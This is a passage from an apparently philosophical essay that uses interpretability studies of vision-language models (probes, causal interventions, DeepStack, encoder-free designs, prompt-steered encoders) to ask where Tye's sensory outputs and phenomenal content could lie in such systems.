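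The best evidence that the models represent more than position in the picture comes from harder scenes, which differ in clutter and camera angle. Probes that Dan had trained on the easier scenes still scored 0.79 and 0.78 on the harder ones, while the probe on picture measurements fell to 0.66. But the probes gave only one depth for each object, so they don't show whether the models represent how depth varies across an object's surface or which way the surface faces, both of which Marr's 2.5-D sketch requires.

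Dan also changed the depth signal to see whether the model's answers would change with it. For statements about which of two objects was closer, Dan swapped the depth components of the tokens covering them and exaggerated the change fourfold. At layer 12, this switched 6.7–8.8% of the answers in the expected direction, compared with 2.1–2.9% for random changes of similar size. This small effect was gone by layer 20, where other changes to the image tokens also made almost no difference.

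In the 8B model, probes read depth best at layer 28, well after the answer has stopped depending on the image tokens. The layer with the best probe score therefore seems to supply nothing to the answer. Tye would not count a description of surfaces at that layer as phenomenal content, however good it was, unless the model used it for some other task.

### From encoded to reported information

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several open models with direct readouts of their vision encoders, on tasks that included judging depth and matching points between pictures. The encoders did well, but the complete models often performed at around chance.

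On the project page for *Hidden in plain sight*, the researchers reject two explanations. Probes at every layer of the language model did about as well as the encoder, so the visual information doesn't fade on the way. Adding a few trained vectors to the prompt helped only a little, so the wording of the question isn't the main problem. When the researchers trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, training the language model helped most, so they place the loss there. But the language model usually has far more weights than the other two parts, so training it might help most even if some of the trouble lay elsewhere.

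Liu and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested image values and answers on the same questions. When asked which of two paintings matched a third in style, LLaVA-OneVision was right 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. They emphasise that on another 33.3% of the questions, the image values gave the right answer and the model didn't. Overall accuracy is a more informative comparison, since guessing would produce many such cases. By the paper's figures, the image values gave the right answer on 81.1% of the questions.

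*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens with colour, material and shape. In 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, the model had encoded the evidence it needed. The lower bounds, which allow for mistakes by the probes, are 77.5% and 61.0%. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that models often attend to the right part of the picture while giving the wrong answer. This is weaker evidence, because a model can attend to a region without extracting the right information from it.

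Some of the loss occurs in the encoder, however. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) attributes most of the loss in counting and in recognising narrow categories to the language model, but finds that encoders themselves represent the spatial arrangement of objects poorly. In its results, the loss also varies widely between models. On one set of ordinary photographs, probes on the encoders of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP both scored 98.0, while the models' written answers scored 38.0 and 70.0 respectively.

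For surface orientation, Zhang and colleagues place the loss at the point where visual information enters the language model. In tests with dotted surfaces, probes detected slant information in the visual parts of four quite different models. The raw patches contained almost none, so the encoders had computed it. The models also performed reasonably after training on the task, which suggests the language models could learn to use the information they received.

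### A lack of words

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, think that language models fail to use visual details for which they have no names. They marked a point in one picture and asked which of four points in another picture corresponded to it. Some points had familiar names, such as the pedal of a bicycle, and others didn't, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. The researchers did the same with the faces of celebrities and strangers, and with ordinary shapes and computer-generated squiggles. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the table gives the better of its accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning, followed by the accuracy of a direct comparison of the image tokens:

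| Task | Named or familiar: answer / image tokens | Unnamed or unfamiliar: answer / image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Points on objects | 65.3% / 68.6% | 47.9% / 61.6% |
| Faces | 85.2% / 92.8% | 65.7% / 74.1% |
| Shapes | 99.9% / 100% | 57.1% / 86.1% |

For points and shapes, the gap between answers and image tokens is much wider when they have no name. For faces, the gap is nearly the same with or without a name. Reasoning in words lowered accuracy on the squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%, apparently because the model made up misleading descriptions.

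Teaching the models arbitrary names for the squiggles closed much of the gap. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better, although it did less to associate different squiggles with different words. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the models could compare the images directly but have learned to match labels instead, and that their design does not require this.

These results fit Tye's idea of nonconceptual content rather well, since the image tokens distinguish squiggles that the model can't name. But a person without concepts for two shades of red can normally still say that they look different, while the model often fails to use the difference between two squiggles even when the question requires it.

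Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, argues that this comparison exaggerates the gap. The readout of the image tokens is given the marked locations, whereas the model has to find them itself. In a matching task with exact copies, the two shapes also consist of identical pixels, so a perfect score is weak evidence of what the network has computed. Zhang therefore trained a different probe on the position from which the model produces its answer. With squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 41% of the time and this probe 64%, while the comparison of marked regions scored 100%. The fairer probe removes much of the apparent gap, but not all of it. The remaining gap was almost the same for squiggles and for shapes with names, which counts against the explanation in terms of words.

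Zhang finds that information is lost in different places in different tasks. With exact copies, the model compares the shapes and the result reaches the answer position, but the answer doesn't depend on it. Removing the signal there, or making it up to four times stronger, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. When the model has to match parts of two different objects, such as the ears of two cats, the image tokens contain enough information to find the match, but the result never reaches the answer position because it is lost earlier, when tokens from one picture draw on tokens from the other.

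Comparisons between pictures have to happen in the language model, because the encoder processes each picture separately. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang traced them to 32 of the model's more than a thousand attention heads, the parallel units in its attention layers. Training only the components of those heads that control where they attend raised accuracy at matching parts by 25–28 points in the two models Zhang trained. This doesn't show that the sensory stage extends into the language model. Someone who compares two photographs side by side uses what vision delivers about each, but the comparison itself could well be a judgement.

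### Can unused information be a sensory output?

Tye says in *Ten Problems* that sensory outputs need not always affect belief, which allows for subjects who aren't paying suitable attention or lack the right concepts. On a generous reading, visual information that a language model fails to use can therefore still be a sensory output, provided the failure comes from a lack of attention or concepts. People in Sperling's experiment never reported most of the letters, but a tone was enough to make any row available.

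The training experiments seem to support the generous reading. Arbitrary names give a model something like concepts of the squiggles. Adjusting 32 attention heads changes which parts of a picture the model uses, which is at least loosely like directing attention. After Zhang's training, the model could use information that the unchanged encoder had already been supplying.

But training can make almost anything available. If engineers connected layer 10 of an encoder to a language model and trained the language model to read it, that wouldn't show that layer 10 had been an output beforehand. The people in Sperling's experiment didn't have to learn anything to use the tone, which makes it plausible that the letters were already available.

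On a stricter reading, a state is poised only if later stages can use it without being changed. Blindsight supports this reading. The brains of people with blindsight must represent what they guess correctly, but this information doesn't put them in a position to form beliefs in the normal way, so Tye can say that it isn't phenomenal. A model that answers a multiple-choice question at chance makes even less use of its visual information than these people do. If the information in blindsight isn't poised, it is hard to see why the model's would be.

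On the strict reading, phenomenal content depends on the quality of the language model, so the same image tokens could become sensory outputs if engineers installed a better one. This may seem objectionable, but Tye's definition already implies something similar, since it identifies outputs by what they supply. The more serious problem is deciding how much failure to allow. People also misjudge slopes and distances, and nobody concludes that their vision gives them no information about either.

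The fairest test is probably to keep the model's weights fixed and vary everything else. If a different question, a hint about where to look or a direct change to the image tokens makes the answers follow the information, it was available. Failure on one type of question wouldn't rule it out. Depth in Qwen3-VL narrowly passes this test, because swapping two objects' depths moved answers about which was closer. The slant information that enters LLaVA-1.5 hasn't clearly passed, since the answers stayed near a few familiar numbers, and improvement after training doesn't count because training changes the weights. Asking which of two surfaces is steeper might show that the information is available without requiring a number. The comparison signal that Zhang found at the answer position fails, but it wouldn't be a sensory output anyway, because it stands for one of four letters and isn't a map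 of anything.

The same test limits where in the language model a sensory output could be. In both Qwen3-VL models, changing depth in the image tokens affected answers at layers 8 and 12, had less effect at layer 16 and had none by layer 20. Text tokens can take visual information from any of the layers before that, so Tye's condition picks out a range of layers rather than a single one. If the language model keeps improving the description of depth within this range, as Dan's probes suggest, the best candidate is somewhere in the middle. In LLaVA-1.5, the tokens that leave the connector are still the better candidate, because Takishita and colleagues found that the language model normally adds little to them. However, their test used the names of body parts, and the result for depth could differ.

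## Models with no single boundary between vision and language

In LLaVA-1.5, visual information enters the language model at one point, after the encoder has finished. Many newer designs have no such point. Qwen3-VL adds visual features at several layers, Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder, and SteerViT lets text into the encoder. Other systems can crop a picture and process the cropped image while they reason.

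### Visual features that enter at several layers

Qwen3-VL uses a modified version of a design called DeepStack. In the original, from *DeepStack* (2024), the language model receives a coarse view of the picture at its input and a higher-resolution view spread over its early layers. In Qwen3-VL, as Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, the encoder's final layer supplies the image tokens at the input. Instead of a higher-resolution view, the model then adds features from three intermediate encoder layers to the same tokens, after each of the first three layers of the language model.

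Suppose *h* is the vector for a patch of the mug's rim after the first layer of the language model, and *v* is the matching vector from an intermediate encoder layer. The second layer then receives *h* + *v*. Since *h* has already passed through one layer of the language model and *v* comes more or less straight from the encoder, we can't place the boundary between vision and language at a single layer.

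According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), DeepStack raised the average score of a test model on 11 benchmarks from 74.7 to 76.0. This shows that the later features help, but not how. Du and colleagues therefore gave the two types of entry different versions of one photograph. For example, the input tokens might come from the original, while the later features for a red bus came from a copy in which the bus was blue. The researchers asked what colour the bus was, and as a control asked about an object they hadn't repainted. The table gives the net share of answers that switched to the new colour, minus the same figure for the control:

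| Model | Only the input tokens show the new colour | Only the later features show it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.5 points | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Granite Vision 4.1 | 18.0 points | 26.6 points |
| Original DeepStack model | 4.7 points | 59.4 points |

Qwen3-VL's later features had no effect on these answers, but they can affect others. With striped shapes, later features that showed the wrong stripe direction switched 20% of the 32B model's answers when the input tokens were clean and 81% when a mild blur had degraded them. When the later features didn't conflict with the input tokens, the same blur caused no errors.

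The later features pass the test from the previous section because they can change answers while the model's weights stay fixed. Tye refers to the "outputs" of sensory modules in the plural, and his account doesn't require them all to leave at the same point. The sensory output of Qwen3-VL could therefore include contributions from four encoder layers. Du and colleagues tested colour, stripes, position and text but not depth, so it is still unclear whether the later features also supply information about it.

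### Models without an encoder

Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the model cuts a picture into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, turns each patch into an image token with essentially one matrix multiplication, and adds information about the patch's position. This step has 35 million parameters, whereas the encoder in the two largest Gemma 4 models has 550 million. The token for a piece of the mug's rim therefore enters the language model as little more than a recoding of its pixels, so any description of surfaces has to develop in layers that also process text.

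Encoder-free models are still a minority. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang et al., November 2026) says that most multimodal models use a pretrained encoder, and four of the five Gemma 4 models have one. But the encoder-free design is no longer just experimental. Adept showed with Fuyu in 2023 that it could work, and in 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, whose small version has 276 billion parameters.

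Researchers disagree about how well encoder-free models will compete with models that have a visual encoder. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) extrapolate from smaller models to predict that encoder-free models will catch up at around 10²² training operations, about a thousandth of what recent flagship models use. Brown and colleagues trained encoder-free models with up to nearly three times 10²² operations, and these still did worse on questions about pictures. The results don't directly contradict each other, because Chen and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text rather than how many questions they answered correctly.

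Brown and colleagues also tried to find out what makes an encoder useful. They use the term "fusion boundary" for the first layer in which image and text tokens can interact. Enlarging the shared network by 0.4 billion parameters didn't close the gap with a model that had an encoder of that size. Adding parameters that only image tokens use did about as well as an encoder, even when those parameters were in the early layers of the shared network. A model can therefore have the specialised visual machinery that Tye's notion of a sensory module requires beyond the fusion boundary, where text can affect it.

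Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured how much models use the arrangement of a picture. They had each model predict the same text alongside the real picture, the picture with its patches shuffled, and a plain grey picture. If *L* is the model's average error in predicting the text, then

global information = *L*(grey) − *L*(shuffled)

layout information = *L*(shuffled) − *L*(real).

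After training on 40 billion tokens, a small model without an encoder had 0.06 units of layout information on pictures of documents, compared with 0.70 for the same model with a pretrained encoder. Large encoder-free models, including Gemma 4 12B, had 0.53–0.76, close to the 0.65–0.82 of recent models with encoders. This is some evidence that large encoder-free models have something like Tye's maplike format, since shuffling the patches would have little effect on a system that ignored their arrangement. But in documents, the arrangement matters mainly for reading words in order, so the scores are weak evidence about how the models represent surfaces.

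### An encoder that develops by itself

Two studies of model layers suggest that the early layers of encoder-free models do the processing that an encoder would otherwise do. Chen and colleagues found that image tokens change much more in the early layers of the language model when there is no encoder, while text tokens change about as much as they do with one. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) examines Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small in more detail.

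Gemma's standard format puts text before pictures, so text could influence the image tokens from the first layer. Harwath and colleagues ran 797 photographs through the model with no caption, with the right caption and with captions from other photographs. They compared the pattern of similarities among the image tokens across these conditions, on a scale where 1 means the patterns are the same. The score stayed close to 1 until layer 12 of 48, then fell quickly.

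The researchers also processed the question, the picture and a sound recording separately up to a chosen layer and only then combined them. They used 1,142 multiple-choice questions that should require all three. Combining the inputs by layer 12 hardly changed accuracy. Combining them later lowered Gemma's accuracy from about 40% to 25%, the level expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that Gemma's early layers process pictures largely without using the text, although the architecture allows them to use it. It isn't evidence that a 2.5-D sketch is ready at layer 12, because Harwath and colleagues didn't test depth or surface orientation. The similarity score would also miss a change that affected every image token in the same way, and averaging over 60 wrong captions for each photograph may have hidden some effects.

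Gemma's early layers already contain category information. Among the first 12 layers, layer 10 was best for classifying images, with an average score of 58.4 on ten tasks. Small versions of SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 scored 73.6 and 70.1. Gemma's early layers resemble an ordinary encoder in this respect too, though a fairly weak one.

### Encoders that receive the prompt

In SteerViT, text affects the vision encoder directly. Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Steerable Visual Representations*. They kept the weights of a 12-layer DINOv2 frozen and inserted six small layers through which the image tokens take in information from a written prompt. If *z* is an image token and *t* is the information it receives from the prompt, the result is

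*z′* = *z* + tanh(α) *t*,

where each inserted layer has its own learned α. Since α starts at 0, and tanh(0) = 0, the prompt has no effect before training. The researchers then trained the new layers by having the network mark the patches that a phrase referred to.

The test used photographs of places such as kitchens and parks, with small objects edited in. Given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, for example, the system had to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl. Ordinary DINOv2 succeeded 44% of the time and SteerViT 96%, but giving SteerViT the name of the wrong object lowered its score by 48 points.

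Some complete multimodal systems work similarly. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) uses an image generator as the encoder and prompts it with the user's question. The language model then answers from features that already depend on the question.

By Pylyshyn's standard, neither encoder is encapsulated. But a prompt might affect how an encoder represents a picture of a mug next to a bowl in two different ways. The prompt "mug" could strengthen whatever the encoder represents about the mug's patches, which would resemble attention. Or knowledge of mugs could alter what the encoder represents, shifting the represented surface towards the shape of a typical mug. Only the second effect would challenge the idea that sensory outputs come before the use of concepts. Researchers could distinguish the two effects by training a probe for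 surface normals and changing only the prompt.

### Systems that look again

In one CueClash test, Dan gave Claude Opus 5.5 one tool for zooming in on the picture and another for running Python programs on its pixels. The two tools matter to Tye's theory in different ways. Zooming in changes an ordinary encoder's input but not its processing, much as leaning closer to a mug does for a person.

A program could instead measure the mug and return the text "210 pixels wide". The number tracks a visible feature and goes straight to the language model, so it has two of the four marks of a sensory output. But it isn't a map of anything, and the model needs the relevant concepts to interpret it. On Tye's account, receiving this text is more like reading a tape measure than seeing the mug's width.

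### Why token order matters

Causal attention, the usual rule, lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so text can affect the image tokens only if it comes before them.

Consider a sequence of four tokens, two for the image, one for the question and one for the answer. Suppose each token is a single number, and each layer replaces it with the average of itself and all earlier tokens. The image tokens start at 2 and 4, the answer token starts at 0, and the question token starts at 0 for one question and 6 for another:

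| Order | Question token | Image tokens after layer 1 | Image tokens after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, image, question, answer | 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 2.5 |
| Image, image, question, answer | 6 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 2.5 |
| Question, image, image, answer | 0 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Question, image, image, answer | 6 | 4 and 4 | 5 and 4.67 |

When the image comes first, changing the question doesn't change the image tokens at any layer, because they take in information only from each other. If the question comes first instead, it affects both image tokens from layer 1 onwards.

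Real layers use learned weights, but the same reasoning applies. In some models, including those of Chen and colleagues, image tokens can also take in information from later image tokens, but text that comes after the picture still can't affect them. So in an encoder-free model with causal attention, encapsulation from the question can hold at every layer or fail at every layer, depending on whether the user enters the picture or the question first. We therefore can't use it to identify one layer as the end of vision.

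The table shows only what is possible, and the size of the effect varies in practice. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared the image tokens inside Qwen3-VL with those for the picture alone, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average was 0.91 when the question came after the picture and 0.86 when it came before, and it fell to 0.62 for the most affected patches. The question can't have lowered the score when it came last, so they attribute the gap between 0.91 and 1 to the standing instructions that precede every picture.

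Researchers also gave the model the picture and the question, then both again in the same order, which improved accuracy on one difficult test by up to 19 points. The question cannot affect how the model processes the first copy of the mug at any layer, but it can affect the second copy. If encapsulation determined where the sensory outputs were, this model would have them at every layer for the first copy and at no layer for the second.

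### What a defender of Tye could say

**These models have no phenomenal content.** This answer has some support in Tye's text, since a system without sensory modules has no sensory outputs, however much visual information it contains.

But feedback alone can't rule out phenomenal content in SteerViT, because it doesn't rule it out in people. In human vision, signals travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones. Tye also accepts that comprehension changes how French sounds and that higher brain centres change how much pain a person feels, without concluding that hearing and pain have no phenomenal content.

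The lack of a separate encoder is no better a reason. An engineer could copy LLaVA-1.5's encoder and connector into the first layers of one large network, leave the text tokens unchanged in those layers and block attention between text and image. The new network would be a single piece of software, but it would compute the same answers from the same intermediate numbers. It would be strange if the copying removed phenomenal content. The answer is plausible only for a model in which no stage processes visual input for the rest of the system, and Gemma 4 12B doesn't seem to be one.

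Tye identifies sensory outputs by what they supply, so the boundary is functional and doesn't have to match a visible gap in the network. Researchers don't find the human visual module by looking for a gap in the brain either. For Gemma, the experiment that combined separately processed inputs gives a rough place to look for the boundary, around layer 12.

Inkling-Small's image tokens hardly change with the text at any of its 42 layers. Yet when Harwath and colleagues processed the inputs separately beyond layer 12, accuracy fell from about 44% to 37%. They found that pictures, sound and text mainly influence each other's processing through the tokens that mark where one type of input ends and another begins. Inkling-Small therefore barely has a boundary if we define it as the point where text starts to change the image tokens, but it has one near layer 12 if we define it as the point where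 the rest of the model starts to depend on having the inputs together. Tye should prefer the second definition, because he cares about what the image tokens supply. But the experiment also involved sound and measured only the final answers, so layer 12 is at best an estimate of where visual processing passes its results to the rest of the model.

A defender of Tye's theory could accept that the boundary is vague and that no exact layer marks the end of vision. Human vision probably has no exact boundary either, as signals circulate among many areas and nobody expects to find a single neuron where vision ends.

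Tye has a special reason to be careful about unclear boundaries, because he argued in his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* that consciousness itself cannot have borderline cases. This is partly why he introduced consciousness\* as a basic ingredient of reality. But phenomenal content can be definitely present without having a precise location, just as a mountain can definitely be there without having an exact edge.

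Tye's claim that phenomenal character is the same thing as phenomenal content causes more difficulty. Suppose layer 10 of a model represents the mug as crimson and layer 14 represents it as a slightly more orange red. If it is vague which layer delivers the sensory output, it is also vague which shade determines what the experience is like. Tye would have to allow experiences whose character is partly indeterminate, or show that the layers in the vague range represent the same content in every respect that matters. Researchers could check the second option by applying the same colour and depth probes to every layer in that range.

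Tye's definition of phenomenal content as PANIC (poised, abstract, nonconceptual, intentional content) doesn't refer to Marr, the 2.5-D sketch or any layer, so a defender could stop looking for a level and count any state with such content as phenomenal. Tye's later requirement that conscious states be in a global workspace also depends on which systems can use a state rather than on where vision ends.

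Mental images give this answer some support. When someone pictures an absent friend's face, memory and thought help to produce the image, so it isn't just the output of a process that began at the eye. But Tye's 1991 theory placed such images in an array much like Marr's sketch.

In *Ten Problems*, however, Tye uses a state's position between the modules and the cognitive system to exclude both early representations and beliefs. Without that criterion, he has to exclude beliefs by requiring that the content be nonconceptual, and he needs another reason to exclude early edge detectors that are available for use. Qwen3-VL is a concrete example of the problem, because it sends some intermediate features directly to the language model.

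The functional answer seems the best of the four because it fits Tye's text most closely and still works if the boundary is somewhat vague. Its main drawback is that each new design needs its own experiments.

### Predictive processing

Andy Clark, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, thinks there is no sharp boundary even in people. In the article *Whatever Next?* (2013) and the book *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), he defends predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory signals. Higher levels send predictions down, and lower levels send back the difference between the prediction and the signal. The brain then adjusts its predictions to reduce that difference.

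In a simple version of the theory, the brain's estimate is

estimate = prediction + *w* × (signal − prediction),

where *w* is greater when the signal is more reliable. Suppose a person expects her mug to be 50 cm away and the signal from her eyes indicates 60 cm. In good light *w* might be 0.8, and the estimate is 58 cm. In near darkness *w* might be 0.2, and the estimate is 52 cm. Clark takes seeing and believing to differ mainly in how they mix expectation and input. If he is right, no stage of vision simply delivers a description of surfaces that expectation hasn't touched.

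A persistent illusion doesn't refute Clark's theory. Knowing that two lines are the same length may not change how they look because the visual system gives more weight to its own predictions. But this defence makes the theory harder to test, since we can explain any success or failure of top-down influence by choosing the weights afterwards.

Ned Block replies that perception and cognition can still differ in format even if each constantly affects the other. Many of the predictions that reach early visual areas also come from other parts of the visual system, so they may be perceptual themselves. In a 2013 commentary on Clark's article, Block and Susanna Siegel also argued that predictive processing makes false predictions about some effects of attention and offers no distinctive explanation of others.

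This reply suits Tye, who also relies on maplike format and nonconceptual content. Clark could answer that format also changes gradually from level to level, and Tye would then have to accept a vague boundary in people. He could accept that more easily than the claim that continuity rules out phenomenal content. LLaVA-1.5's encoder receives no predictions from the language model, so if phenomenal content required a clean break between perception and cognition, LLaVA-1.5 would be a better candidate for it than a human being.

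### Engineering Sentience

Engineers could also design a boundary instead of looking for one. In *Engineering Sentience*, Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) sketch a system in which separate sensory networks supply a central system that reasons and chooses actions. They suggest that progress in language models has made such a central system easier to build.

They define functional sentience as the capacity to process sensory signals that are both assertoric and qualitative. An assertoric signal seems to show how the world is and is hard to ignore. For example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, persists even for people who have measured the lines. In the proposed design, other networks tag each sensory signal with an estimate of its reliability. The central system can then reject what a signal indicates without erasing the signal.

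A signal is qualitative if the central system can use it immediately, if it reflects the system's own state, and if it has a definite place in a space of similarities. Suppose a sensory network represents red as (9, 1), pink as (7, 3) and blue as (1, 9). Red is then about 2.8 from pink and about 11.3 from blue. The central system receives each colour's location in this space, so it has direct access to the fact that red is more like pink than like blue. It doesn't need to inspect the raw signal or infer this from what people have written about colours.

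Demin and colleagues contrast this with a module that passes on only a label such as "yellow cat". The central system could reason with the label but would lose the differences between shades of yellow. Their design resembles Tye's theory in that the sensory information is much finer than the system's categories and is directly available for reasoning and action.

Their requirement that signals be assertoric also leaves little room for thought to change sensory signals. SteerViT fits this requirement poorly, because a new prompt changes its image tokens even when the picture stays the same. An ordinary encoder fits better, although the language model may fail to use the fine differences in the encoder's tokens.

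Demin and colleagues present a sketch rather than a working system, and they don't claim that such a machine would be conscious in the way people are. Their account of sensory signals also differs from Tye's. Suppose a second machine has a camera that swaps two colour channels, so that blue objects produce (9, 1) and red objects produce (1, 9). The similarity relations among states are exactly the same in both machines. But if each machine was built to work this way, Tye's definition implies that (9, 1) represents red in the first and blue in the second, so the same state has different phenomenal content in each.
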